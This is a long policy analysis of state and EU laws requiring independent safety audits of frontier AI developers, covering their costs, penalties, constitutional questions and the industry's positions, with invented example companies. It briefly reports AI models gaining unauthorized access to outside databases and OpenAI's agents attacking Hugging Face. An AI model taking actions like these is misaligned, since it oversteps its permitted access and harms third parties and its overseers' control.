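Kudon called audits an "expensive requirement" for start-ups with few or no lawyers. Bos argued that smaller companies suffer "disproportionate harm from compliance burdens that large incumbents can more easily absorb". Reed (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs AI regulation critics say harms innovation, ‘picks winners’* that critics at the signing said the law "picks winners".

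The objection that audits burden small companies more is economically sound, because part of an audit's cost is the same for a company of any size. SB 1047 had no revenue threshold, but lawmakers have since answered most of the objection by adding one to later bills. California's committee proposed it for SB 53 specifically to spare smaller start-ups. California and Illinois both set the threshold at $500 million, so every $1 million an audit costs is less than 0.2% of a covered developer's annual revenue.

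Kudon had two answers to this. He warned that small companies adapting large models could fall under the definition of a frontier developer. But SB 53's definition, which Illinois closely tracks, counts a company only if it has itself used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of computing power. Even a start-up that met this definition would not need an audit until its revenue passed $500 million. Kudon also said that "$500 million dollars in revenue is actually not that much money" in a fast-growing industry. More companies will probably pass that threshold as the industry grows, but companies with that much revenue can afford lawyers.

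The thresholds have also drawn criticism for exempting small developers. In their September 2025 letter on SB 53, the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade groups CCIA and TechNet objected that such developers "can develop hugely influential and potentially risky models", and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. They also quoted a warning in the California report by Bommasani and colleagues that thresholds based on company size may cover large firms in other industries that are only exploring AI.

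That could happen, since a large bank could afford the roughly $56 million estimated earlier for a training run of 10^26 operations. The bank would then need a yearly Illinois audit, while a well-funded laboratory with a more dangerous model but no sales would not. The research-spending threshold in California's AB 1 would fit the risk better, though it would again cover some start-ups.

NetChoice also predicts that frontier development will move from Illinois to states with clearer rules or none. But a developer would gain little by moving its offices if the three state laws work as a national standard, as Davis Wright Tremaine argues. To avoid the Illinois law, it would also have to stop doing business in the state.

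### Models that anyone can modify

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download a model, change it and run it on their own computers. Developers can't withdraw these open-weight models or watch how people use them. In 2024 the California Chamber of Commerce objected that SB 1047 might make developers liable for "downstream uses over which they have no control". The coalition asked in 2025 for SB 53 to exclude models that unaffiliated parties had substantially modified. In 2026 the Consumer Technology Association complained that SB 315 did not clearly address liability in such cases.

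These objections concern liability, and the Illinois audit requirement creates very little of it. According to CNHI, the amendments to SB 315 clarified that the bill creates no civil liability. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, so a victim can't sue a developer under it. Audit findings might still be used as evidence in an ordinary negligence case.

Suppose Alder publishes its model's weights, and a stranger removes the safeguards and uses the model to fix a failed attempt at growing a pathogen. The Illinois auditor would not hold Alder responsible for the stranger's actions. If Alder had promised in its framework to test a version without safeguards before publishing the weights, the auditor would check whether it had run that test, which Alder could have done whether or not it controlled the model afterwards.

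An adequacy review would be harder on open-weight developers. A little fine-tuning can change a model's behavior, so an auditor under SB 1047 might have concluded that no safeguard on a dangerous open-weight model would survive its release, and that Alder should not have published it. That severe result for Alder would have come from the bill's standard of care, and a state inspector applying the same standard could have reached it too.

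### Free speech and private power

An audit mandate could also raise constitutional questions, but the 2026 letters from NetChoice, CCIA and the Consumer Technology Association contain no constitutional argument or threat to sue. NetChoice's omission is a little surprising because it has challenged several state technology laws on free speech grounds.

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people or companies speak, and Illinois requires developers to publish what an auditor found. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require a lawyer's advertisements to include factual, uncontroversial information about the terms of service. Courts are more suspicious of laws that demand opinions on sensitive subjects. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court for the western states upheld an order blocking a California requirement that online businesses report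 on the risk of exposing children to harmful content. Weeks later, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it ruled against another California law that required social media companies to report how they moderate categories such as hate speech.

Those cases involved judgments about lawful speech, and they don't bind Illinois courts. An auditor who reports that Birch skipped two reviews is stating facts about its conduct, so the Illinois duty looks fairly safe from legal challenge. A law that made Alder publish an outsider's opinion that its safeguards are inadequate would be more vulnerable. The clause deleted from California's SB 53 would have avoided most of this problem, because it did not make the developer publish the findings.

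Audit mandates already exist in related fields. Cooley (2026) cites the European Union's Digital Services Act and a South Carolina law on the design of online services for children. But the European law doesn't have to satisfy the First Amendment, and the fact that legislators passed a law is no evidence that American courts will uphold it.

The other constitutional argument is that a government may not hand its power over companies to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that let a majority of coal producers and miners set wages and hours for the rest. TechNet's Ninia Linero came closest to this argument, but objected on policy grounds. Linero told an Illinois committee that the state would be "requiring private actors to make highly subjective determinations" without national standards or clear guidance.

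An Illinois auditor has nothing like that power. The auditor can't write rules, fine anyone or stop a release, and the attorney general can disagree with the report. The argument would have been stronger against the June 2024 version of SB 1047, under which a private auditor could have kept a model off the market by refusing a certificate. California would have replied that it accredited the auditors and set the standards they applied.

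## The case for mandatory audits, and the case that they are too weak

Some supporters of audit mandates defend the Illinois law as the first real check on AI companies' promises, while others think it requires so little that a careless company could pass.

### Why a published framework needs an outside check

California and New York require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but Akerman points out that neither state has a clear way to verify that they do. An attorney general can sue a company for breaking its framework but must first learn of the breach, and the evidence is inside the company. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) warned in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without outside verification, California may enforce its law only in fairly egregious cases. Birch, the invented company with the harmless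 model, could skip its quarterly reviews for years, and the state would probably find out only if an employee complained.

Companies in other industries have hidden what they knew about the harm their products do. The California report by Bommasani and colleagues, which endorses no particular bill, describes how tobacco companies confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful while paying for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The companies' secrecy ended in a 1998 settlement that cost them an estimated $200 billion or more over 25 years. ExxonMobil's researchers modeled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that disclosure isn't enough, because a company can distort what it discloses. They also think verification would help honest companies, which could point to it if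 they were sued.

These companies concealed research about harm, so an auditor who checked only whether they had followed their own procedures might have found nothing. The most relevant part of the Illinois audit is the check for false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, because the auditor can compare a company's public statements with its internal records.

*The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, by Josephine Schwab, a research associate with the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, recounts a case of self-certification in aviation. The US aviation regulator gradually let Boeing employees take over certification work. Commercial pressure then contributed to poor scrutiny of a flawed control system on the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes.

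Requiring companies to publish more would solve only part of the problem, because there are good reasons to keep much of the evidence secret. A terrorist might learn from a full record of biology tests at Alder, the invented company with the textbook quiz, which failed experiments the model can rescue. A detailed account of how Alder protects its model weights would help a thief. An auditor can read both and publish only the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as verification based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". The need to keep such information secret seems the best reason to want auditors as well as disclosure, although readers then have to trust the auditor.

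AI companies already let in some outside evaluators voluntarily, but they can refuse any evaluator or limit the evaluation to work that reflects well on them. In September 2026 a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Future of Life Institute asked the Senate to make audits mandatory and independent. In its letter, published by ARI (2026), the coalition wrote that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

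A developer can discourage outside scrutiny that it has no duty to accept. According to Bommasani and colleagues, developers' terms of service often prohibit safety research, and in March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for protection from bans and lawsuits. The Illinois audit doesn't help independent researchers, because it gives access only to the firm that the company hires.

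The law's supporters in Illinois made the same case. Senator Edly-Allen, its sponsor, wanted safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to an announcement by the Illinois Senate Democrats. Steve Wimmer of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that commented on the bill's wording, said that it "replaces blind trust with verifiable disclosure". In the coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (2026), Bruce Barcott compares the new auditors to the accounting firms that check large companies' books and stake their reputations on the result.

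The comparison with accounting makes the Illinois law look stronger than it is. An accounting firm checks a company's books against accounting rules that the company didn't write, and the aviation regulator has its own standards for aircraft. An Illinois auditor mostly checks a developer against a document the developer wrote. Both examples therefore support a stronger audit than the one Illinois adopted.

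In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing California's SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend letting companies design their own safety practices while the government verifies their claims. They consider verification more urgent than it was a year ago because models have since found previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. They call SB 53 a critical first step but want California to strengthen its system for assessing models. Singer was also a lead writer of the earlier California report, and several other people contributed to both, so the Carnegie report isn't independent confirmation of the earlier one. One of those shared contributors, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has since joined Anthropic, and a member of the Carnegie advisory group has joined OpenAI.

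### What OpenAI and Anthropic said about each bill

OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote letters about SB 1047 on August 21, 2024, eight days before it passed. OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should handle threats to national security, that states would compete with it for scarce experts, and that companies and engineers might leave California. OpenAI did not mention audits in its letter. Senator Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). He was nearly right, because OpenAI objected mainly to state rather than federal regulation.

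In a July letter that went through the bill's duties one by one, Anthropic (2024) declined to support the bill without amendments. It wanted companies to decide what went into their safety protocols. Unless a catastrophe had happened or was imminent, it wanted the state to enforce only the requirements that companies publish their protocols, follow them and tell the truth about them. It explained that applying its own policy to a product launch for the first time had uncovered many ambiguities. The letter didn't mention the yearly audit, which was already in the bill.

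After the August amendments, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it wasn't certain. This time it did discuss the audits. The state would write binding rules for auditors, who would have to measure compliance with a duty of "reasonable care". Anthropic thought this could produce well-defined standards and a working audit industry if the state handled it well, but that poor rules could lead to audits that missed the core safety questions. It also listed third-party auditors among the ways to keep regulation adaptable.

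The companies moved closer together in 2026, though OpenAI first backed a rival Illinois bill, SB 3444, testifying for it in April (PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*). WIRED reported that OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, later called the blanket support an oversight and said the company had never supported the bill's liability shield. By the end of May, OpenAI had endorsed SB 315. Anthropic says it was the first AI lab to endorse that bill, and at the signing its head of state government relations, Cesar Fernandez, praised Illinois for pairing transparency with independent verification.

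On June 10, Anthropic asked Congress to require independent safety tests of the most powerful models, and not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal one (Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws without setting federal standards*, 2026). That request came a month before the FRONTIER Act, so it isn't an endorsement of the bill. On September 15, OpenAI backed the bill's audit requirement, its first support for a federal mandate of this kind (CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). In October, a leaked AI bill of its own put Anthropic on the defensive (Gold's *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, 2026).

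The companies' motives are hard to know from outside, but some circumstances changed, and the bills are very different. Under SB 1047, an auditor would have had to consider whether a company took reasonable care. Illinois lets the company write its own framework, then requires it to publish the framework, follow it and be honest. This is close to what Anthropic proposed in July 2024, with an audit added, so Anthropic's position may have changed less than it seems. It did accept a 72-hour deadline for incident reports in Illinois, after asking in 2024 for 15 days instead of 72 hours.

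OpenAI's support for SB 315 is a bigger change, because in 2024 the company objected to states regulating frontier models at all. It may have changed its position because Congress had still not acted, while several states were adopting nearly identical laws. MultiState reports that OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism" and sees the matching laws as the basis of a national standard. OpenAI's support for the FRONTIER Act is less of a change, because the company had asked for federal rules all along.

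OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and senators cited the attack in an August letter demanding federal action (Senator Warner's office, 2026). The attack might also help explain OpenAI's position in September, but not its support for SB 315 in May, which came before the attack.

The endorsements are good evidence that two of the companies most affected think they can accept the Illinois audit. Companies sometimes support demanding rules, so the endorsements don't show that the audit is weak, but they also don't show that it would catch many problems.

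### The developer writes most of the rules

Critics who want more than Illinois requires begin with developers' own safety frameworks. ARI's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026) argues that if companies may define safety on their own terms, "there are no standards". ARI wants the federal government to test models and inspect safety practices itself, and to confirm both that each developer's framework is adequate and that the developer follows it. Under its proposal, accredited private auditors could add to this work but not replace it.

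Schwab compares an audit that checks only compliance to a detective who checks only whether a suspect's alibi is internally consistent. New York's RAISE Act, which Schwab was discussing, has no audit but penalizes companies for breaking their own frameworks. Schwab argues that this penalty rewards companies for promising little. Illinois has the same penalty. Even Anthropic warned in its August 2024 letter that, under transparency rules alone, companies could declare "very weak" safety practices and face only public disapproval.

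The Illinois text mostly supports this criticism. A framework must cover ten topics, including the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but the company may set those thresholds wherever it likes. The framework must also describe how the company approaches incorporating national and international standards, so a company that ignored them would at least have to admit it or make a false statement.

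A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. Suppose Alder has promised extra safeguards for any model that gets more than 60% of the biology questions right, and its new model gets 64%. Alder could raise the threshold to 70%, release the model without the safeguards, and publish the new framework up to 30 days after changing it. It would have to justify the change and summarize the test results when it released the model, so an attentive reader might notice. But the auditor would have no broken promise to report, unless Alder had violated its own procedure for updating the framework.

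Schwab would have assessors do four jobs:

- check compliance with the framework;
- repeat the developer's capability tests independently;
- attack the safeguards to see whether they hold;
- judge whether the framework is adequate.

Illinois clearly requires only the first. An Illinois auditor might repeat a test to find out whether a public claim was misleading, but the Act does not explicitly require it.

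### Models released between audits

A yearly audit can come long after a model's release. *Check Before Launch*, from the think tank Third Way, calls for mandatory independent oversight during development, so that a reviewer could flag a dangerous model before the company released it. Schwab would require an assessment even earlier, before large training runs, and another after any critical safety incident, neither of which Illinois requires.

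The Illinois audit can cover models released between visits. When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. The auditor can later compare those summaries with the full records.

The weakness of these audits is that their findings can come long after a model's release. If Alder released a model in February 2029 and its auditor started work that December, the auditor might sign the report in February 2030 and Alder might publish it in March. By then the model would have been on the market for 13 months. An auditor who found a false statement could discourage future ones, but could do little about harm the model had already caused.

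The Act also doesn't specify what period the audit has to cover. A clause deleted from California's SB 53 would have required auditors to assess whether the developer had complied over the past year, but Illinois just requires an "independent audit of compliance". A conscientious auditor would cover the whole year, but a cheaper one could arguably satisfy the text by examining the company's practices in December without looking at a February release.

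For models it uses only internally, a developer must send the state a summary of its risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The summaries are more frequent than the audit, but no outsider checks them when they arrive.

### What "substantially complied" leaves out

Because the Act doesn't define substantial compliance, an auditor can give a good overall verdict to a company that broke some of its promises. The standard for fines is stricter. Section 25 allows a fine whenever a large developer "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", with no mention of substantial compliance, and the amount depends on how serious the violation is.

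Leaving a breach out of the audit report therefore doesn't excuse it. The attorney general could still fine Birch for the safety officer's late signature even if the auditor had treated it as a slip, but would have to hear about it from someone other than the auditor. The Act helps by protecting employees who report violations, though an employee is less likely to report a late signature than a serious danger.

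Even a serious finding may not reach officials in full. Schwab argues that confidentiality agreements should never keep an assessor's findings from regulators. Illinois lets the developer impose "confidentiality requirements" on the auditor, and officials receive only a redacted report. The Act's whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which seems to mean the developer's staff, not the auditor's. An auditor who believed a redaction hid something dangerous might therefore have no protected way under the Act to tell the attorney general.

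### A bad report does not stop a release

The critics are also right that nothing in the Illinois Act makes a model's release depend on the result of an audit. The attorney general can sue for a fine if the report reveals a violation, but the company can keep selling the model in the meantime.

Starting in 2027, the Act requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before it can build, release or run its frontier models in Illinois. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. The developer doesn't have to pass its safety audit before it can operate. The penalty for not filing the statement is only $1,000 a day, so the filing requirement isn't much of a barrier.

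A review before release can also be weak. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticized a proposed framework under which the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have to test models before release. The Center couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the Center missed its deadline, so the rule's effect would depend on whether the Center had enough staff to test models on time. Removing the deadline would make the rule stricter, but an understaffed Center could delay safe models as well as dangerous ones.

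Third Way says it doesn't want to give the government a standing veto over releases, and argues that the government already has one. According to the senators' August letter, the Commerce Department used a rarely invoked power in June 2026 to direct Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 model. A damning Illinois report could conceivably lead federal officials to do something similar. But the senators had serious concerns about the process behind the administration's actions, and a discretionary power is a poor substitute for a rule about what happens after a failed audit.

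### Start modestly and tighten later

Defenders of the Illinois law can accept most of this and still think the state was right to start with a modest requirement. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights calls the audit "relatively modest" and sees that as a strength, because experts generally agree that safety benchmarks are still contested. The center wants Illinois's emergency management agency to issue non-binding guidance on what makes an audit adequate. It also wants other states to set standards for the frameworks themselves.

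Singer and colleagues similarly argue that SB 53 is a sensible place to start because it produces evidence, whereas acting too early may entrench bad rules and acting too late may leave people exposed. Audits would add to that evidence by showing which promises companies break and which are too vague to check.

Schwab replies that a legislature should require adequacy assessments first and let a regulator set the criteria later. That would get the work started sooner, but a company could receive an adverse verdict before the criteria were written.

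A modest first rule can grow stricter over time, or it can become the rule that an industry defends. Bommasani and colleagues describe how building codes became strict through long trial and error while construction continued. They also describe the first US cigarette warning, a single line in 1966 that companies had lobbied for in place of something stronger, and argue that this weak label held back changes in smoking that a better one could have achieved.

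Illinois has only a limited way to tighten its law. Each year the emergency management agency must send the legislature and the governor a report with any changes it recommends, but it can't make those changes itself. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it wanted regulators to be able to update the rules as the technology changed. The agency's first report is due by January 1, 2029. Since a developer can wait until December 2028 to hire its first auditor, the agency may have to write that report before it has read any audits.

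The case for starting modestly is persuasive on adequacy, where the science is immature, but it doesn't justify leaving gaps that lawmakers could close now without new science. Illinois could have copied SB 1047's requirement that promises be clear enough for an outsider to check, its provision letting the attorney general demand the full report, and the clause deleted from California's SB 53 that specified the period an audit had to cover.

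## What audits and penalties would cost a developer

A developer under an audit law has to pay for the audit, and it may also face fines or court orders if it breaks the law. Opponents of SB 1047 complained mostly about the penalties, which could have reached hundreds of millions of dollars after a disaster. But a company that merely skipped its audit would not have owed a fine.

### SB 1047's penalties

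Section 22606 of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have let the attorney general sue a developer for up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train its model, and up to 30% for later violations. The calculation excluded salaries, data and failed experiments. It priced computing power at average cloud rates at the time of training, whatever the company had paid. A developer that trained cheaply on its own chips could therefore have owed more than 10% of what it spent on computing power for a first violation.

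For a $100 million training run, about the cheapest the bill covered, the limit would have been $10 million for a first fine and $30 million for later ones. For a $1 billion run, the limits would have been $100 million and $300 million. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model could have become a developer by spending a little over $10 million. It's unclear whether the calculation of its fine would have included the cost of the original training. If not, its maximum first fine could have been as low as about $1 million.

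These fines applied only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or if it constituted "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". Lawyers could have argued about whether "imminent" applied to "threat" as well as "risk".

The developer and the attorney general could also have argued about how to count violations, because the bill doesn't settle this. Suppose a terrorist kills people using a model from Alder, the invented company that tested its model with a textbook biology quiz. The attorney general might claim that Alder broke three duties: it tested the model badly, left out safeguards, and released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. If a court treated these as a first violation and two later ones, the penalty limit would be 70% of the computing cost, or $700 million for a $1 billion training run. The court could just as well have treated the whole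 episode as one violation.

The attorney general could also have sought a court order, damages, attorney's fees and "any other relief that the court deems appropriate". The bill allowed punitive damages too, which California law reserves for malice, oppression or fraud. A court could have made affiliated companies pay if they had arranged their structure to avoid liability unreasonably, for example by putting the model in a subsidiary with no money.

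SB 1047 had separate fines for auditors. In setting them, the drafters mistakenly cited paragraph (6) of the audit subsection instead of paragraph (7), which banned misrepresentation. A dishonest auditor would probably still have been liable, because the same provision covered auditors who intentionally or recklessly violated any other paragraph of the subsection, and knowing misrepresentation is intentional.

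The penalty amounts contain another slip. The bill set a limit of $50,000 "for a first violation of Section 22604", but that section is about companies that operate large computing clusters. Read literally, the bill gave no figure for an auditor's first violation. The limit was $100,000 for each later violation and $10 million in total for related violations. If the drafters meant the $50,000 limit to apply to auditors too, a firm with an audit contract worth millions would have had more to fear from losing its reputation than from the fine.

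### Skipping the audit and causing a disaster

Birch, the invented company that skipped reviews and has a harmless model, decides not to hire an auditor. This would have violated SB 1047, but the fines based on computing cost would not apply because nobody has been hurt and its model poses no threat.

In the discussion of *Guide to SB 1047*, a 2024 explainer, someone asked whether a company could be sued for having no safety protocol or no third-party audit. The reply was that a company that published no protocol would violate the statute, and that the state could seek an injunction. Skipping the audit would also have violated the statute, so the attorney general could have asked a court to order Birch to hire an auditor and pay the state's legal costs. If Birch ignored the order, the court could have held it in contempt.

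The one exception would be if Alder had skipped its audit because it knew what the auditor would find. The attorney general might then have argued that skipping it was itself a threat to public safety, though it's hard to say whether a court would have agreed.

Section 25 of the Illinois General Assembly's text lets the attorney general seek a penalty when a large developer fails to have an independent audit, breaks its own framework, makes a false statement about catastrophic risk, fails to report a critical safety incident, or doesn't publish or send a required document. The attorney general can do this even if nobody was hurt. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, with a limit of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

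Suppose Birch does hire an Illinois auditor, who reports two skipped quarterly reviews and a late signature. If each breach counts separately, the Act allows penalties of up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the other two, or $7 million in total. A court would probably set a much lower figure for lapses this minor.

Suppose Alder has kept every promise in its framework and made no false statements, and terrorists then use its model to kill hundreds of people. If Alder reports the incident on time, it owes no penalty under section 25. Victims could still sue under ordinary negligence law, because the Act leaves other legal duties in place. The Illinois Act therefore penalizes Birch but not Alder, while SB 1047 would have done the reverse.

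The Illinois approach makes more sense for an audit, which is supposed to find danger before anyone is hurt. A fine that depends on harm comes too late, and a company that has just caused a catastrophe may be unable to pay it. Still, Illinois has no penalty in proportion to a catastrophe, and a law about catastrophic risk ought to have one.

### The other laws

California's enacted law does not require audits and sets a lower maximum fine. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) allows fines of up to $1 million per violation for large developers, on much the same grounds as in Illinois, and the maximum does not rise for repeat violations. Lawmakers had cut it from $10 million.

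New York's RAISE Act has the same limits as Illinois, $1 million and then $3 million, according to Latham & Watkins's comparison of the three laws. The version New York's legislature passed in June 2025 allowed $10 million and $30 million, so lawmakers in both states cut the maximum by 90% before the rules took effect.

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide revenue in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so if the developer intentionally or negligently breaks its duties under the Act, including by refusing the Commission access to a model. Skipping an outside evaluation under the voluntary code of practice isn't a separate offense, but it could make it harder for the developer to show that it met those duties.

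The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan emphasizes enforcement powers rather than fines in its summary of AB 1. An emergency order can cost a developer far more than any fine in the state laws. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). That is about $185 million a day, so an order that cut its sales by a tenth for one day would cost Anthropic more than $18 million.

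### How large the fines are for a real company

The table compares the maximum fines with the revenue of two companies. One has just over $500 million in annual revenue, about the minimum for a large developer under the state laws. The other is Anthropic, at its third-quarter revenue rate of roughly $128,000 a minute.

| Maximum fine | Where it applies | Share of annual revenue at the $500 million company | Time Anthropic needs to take in that much |
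|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Illinois and New York, first violation; SB 53, each violation | 0.2% | 8 minutes |
| $3 million | Illinois and New York, each later violation | 0.6% | 23 minutes |
| $10 million | SB 1047, $100 million training run, first violation with harm or threat | 2% | 1.3 hours |
| $30 million | SB 1047, $100 million run, later violation | 6% | 3.9 hours |
| $100 million | SB 1047, $1 billion run, first violation | 20% | 13 hours |
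| $300 million | SB 1047, $1 billion run, later violation | 60% | 39 hours |
| 3% of annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | EU AI Act | A little over 3% | About 11 days |

Fortune also reported that Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter. A $3 million fine would have increased that loss by only about half a percent, which is very hard to call onerous.

SB 1047's fines could have been severe for a start-up that spent more on training than it earned. If the company spent $1 billion of investors' money on a training run and had $500 million in annual sales, a second violation could have cost it $300 million, or 60% of a year's revenue. The complaint about harsh penalties therefore had some basis, though such a company would first have had to break the law and hurt or endanger people.

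The European limit on fines rises with a company's revenue. If the Commission based a fine on Anthropic's 2026 revenue, the third quarter alone would bring the limit to at least $510 million, and a full year at that rate would bring it to about $2 billion. It's the only penalty in the table large enough to matter financially to a company of Anthropic's size.

### What the audit itself might cost

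Nobody has yet carried out an audit under the Illinois Act, so there is no market price. The European Commission did estimate costs for much smaller AI systems when it proposed the AI Act in 2021. It put the cost of verifying that a high-risk system met the rules at €3,000 to €7,500, or roughly 2% to 4% of the price of an average system, which it took to be about €170,000. The same share of a $100 million training run would be about $2 million to $4 million, but there is little reason to expect audit costs to grow in step with computing power, since a model that took ten times as many operations to train doesn't require ten times as many interviews to audit.

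Suppose Birch hires eight auditors who each work 500 hours, about three months, at $500 an hour. Their fee would be $2 million. Suppose also that Birch's own engineers, lawyers and managers spend 6,000 hours finding records, sitting through interviews and checking the draft, at $250 an hour. That adds $1.5 million, for a total of $3.5 million. These inputs are guesses. The total would be 0.7% of revenue for a company with $500 million a year, and Anthropic takes in that much in less than half an hour. If the true cost is ten times higher, it would be 7% of the smaller company's revenue, a serious expense, and about four and a half hours of Anthropic's.

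The security conditions that Illinois lets developers impose could raise the fee, because auditors who can't take notes work more slowly. If these conditions made the work take 50% longer, Birch's $2 million fee would rise to $3 million.

A company also needs internal controls for an auditor to check. Latham & Watkins suggests that developers prepare by naming a senior person to be responsible for AI safety, setting up board oversight, documenting how staff should escalate incidents, and reviewing compliance periodically. It expects companies that already comply with the California and New York laws to need only modest adjustments for most of the Illinois Act. A company without these controls would have to pay for them, but it would be odd to count all of that expense as a cost of the audit. If Birch has promised quarterly reviews, for example, it has to do them even if no one audits it.

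Under section 18 of the Illinois Act, each large developer must also pay a share of what the state's emergency management agency spends on administering the Act. The Act sets no limit on this fee. If the agency spent $3 million a year and six companies shared it equally, each would pay $500,000 on top of the cost of the audit. If only two companies shared it, each would pay $1.5 million.

### What Sarbanes-Oxley audits cost

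Listed American companies have a similar duty under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires a company's managers to assess its internal controls over financial reporting, the procedures meant to keep errors and fraud out of the accounts. Larger companies must also have an outside auditor examine those controls. The Illinois auditor similarly has to write a detailed assessment of a developer's internal controls.

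The early cost forecasts were far too low. In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies, estimated that the managers' part of the work would cost an average of $91,000 a year, excluding the auditor's fee. In March 2005 Financial Executives International, an association of finance chiefs, published a survey of 217 companies, whose costs in their first year under the rule averaged $4.36 million. Of this, $1.3 million went to the auditors and about $3.1 million to the companies' own staff, consultants and software, more than 30 times the commission's estimate for that part.

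The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the surveyed companies were large, with average revenue of $5 billion, and the association represents the people who had to do the work. The average cost was still less than 0.1% of revenue. But the gap is a good reason to distrust any confident early forecast of AI audit costs, including the rough budget for Birch. It also suggests that the auditor's fee may be less than half of the total cost. If the ratio of Birch's other costs to a $2 million fee were the same as in the survey, those costs would be $4.7 million instead of $1.5 million, and the total would be $6.7 million, or 1.3% of its revenue.

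Costs fell after regulators replaced the auditing standard in 2007. Auditors had been testing many minor controls, partly because the old standard encouraged it, and the new one focused on the controls most likely to matter. A 2009 Securities and Exchange Commission study found that the average cost for companies with the outside audit had dropped 19%, from $2.87 million to $2.33 million. Some of the drop may have come from experience rather than the new standard. AI audits could also be expensive in the first year and cheaper afterward, but Illinois has given no agency the power to replace a wasteful standard with a better one.

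The US Government Accountability Office, which conducts investigations for Congress, reported in 2006 that companies with a market value of $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees per $100 of revenue, compared with $0.13 for those worth more than $1 billion. A company with $500 million in revenue would pay $5.7 million at the higher rate and $650,000 at the lower one. Even the smaller developers under the Illinois Act would probably pay closer to the lower rate, because a frontier developer with that much revenue is likely to be worth well over $1 billion.

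In *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), the same office looked at companies that lost their exemption from the outside audit of controls. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year of the change. This is much less than the early surveys suggest, but these companies paid only for the extra work because they already had an auditor who knew their books, which an AI developer hiring its first auditor does not.

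The Sarbanes-Oxley figures are a good guide to the general pattern, in which fixed costs weigh more on small companies, internal work can cost more than the auditor, and the first year is the most expensive. They are a much weaker guide to the dollar amount. Financial auditors have a detailed standard, thousands of trained staff and decades of practice, and AI auditors have much less of each, which should push prices up. But a developer may have less to audit, with a few hundred people working on frontier safety and one framework to check, while a large manufacturer has warehouses, payrolls and subsidiaries in dozens of countries.

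### What European platform audits cost

The EU's Digital Services Act is a closer comparison in one respect, because its first auditors had no established standard for a good risk assessment, and AI auditors would be in the same position. Since 2023, the Act has required online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for a yearly independent audit of their compliance, including how they assess and reduce risks to society.

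In the impact assessment for its 2020 proposal, the European Commission estimated that each audit would cost between €55,000 and €545,000 a year. Even the top figure is well below the budget for Birch. However, the Commission wanted the law and made this forecast years before the first audit, and the experience with Sarbanes-Oxley shows that such forecasts can be badly wrong. Under the final rules, auditors must also reach a conclusion on each duty with reasonable assurance, meaning a high degree of confidence, which takes more testing than a quick look at documents. Illinois doesn't specify how confident its auditors must be, so a developer there could buy a cheaper audit that provides less assurance.

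Fines under the Digital Services Act are far larger than those in Illinois. A platform that breaks the Act risks up to 6% of its worldwide revenue, so paying for a more thorough audit can be a sensible precaution, while an Illinois developer has little financial reason to do so.

### Waiting for the auditor

A delayed release could cost far more than the auditor or the fine. Suppose a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 10%, or $18.5 million a day. A two-week delay would then cost about $259 million in sales, more than 70 times the rough budget for the audit. Some of those sales would be delayed rather than lost. Customers might keep using the old model in the meantime, but some might switch to a competitor.

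Neither the Illinois audit nor the one in SB 1047's final text would cause such a delay. The certificate in the bill's June 2024 version could have, and at this scale a two-week wait would have mattered more than any plausible fee. Supporters of pre-release reviews have to answer this objection, perhaps by setting a deadline for the reviewer or starting the review during training.

An audit may still delay a launch, because the people who can explain a biology test to an auditor are often the ones who have to run it before the next launch. If Alder's five biologists each spend three weeks with the auditor, Alder loses 15 weeks of expert work and has to either launch later or test less thoroughly. Alder could avoid most of this by scheduling the audit between launches, which is easier with a yearly audit than with a review after every release.

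### Paying the fine instead

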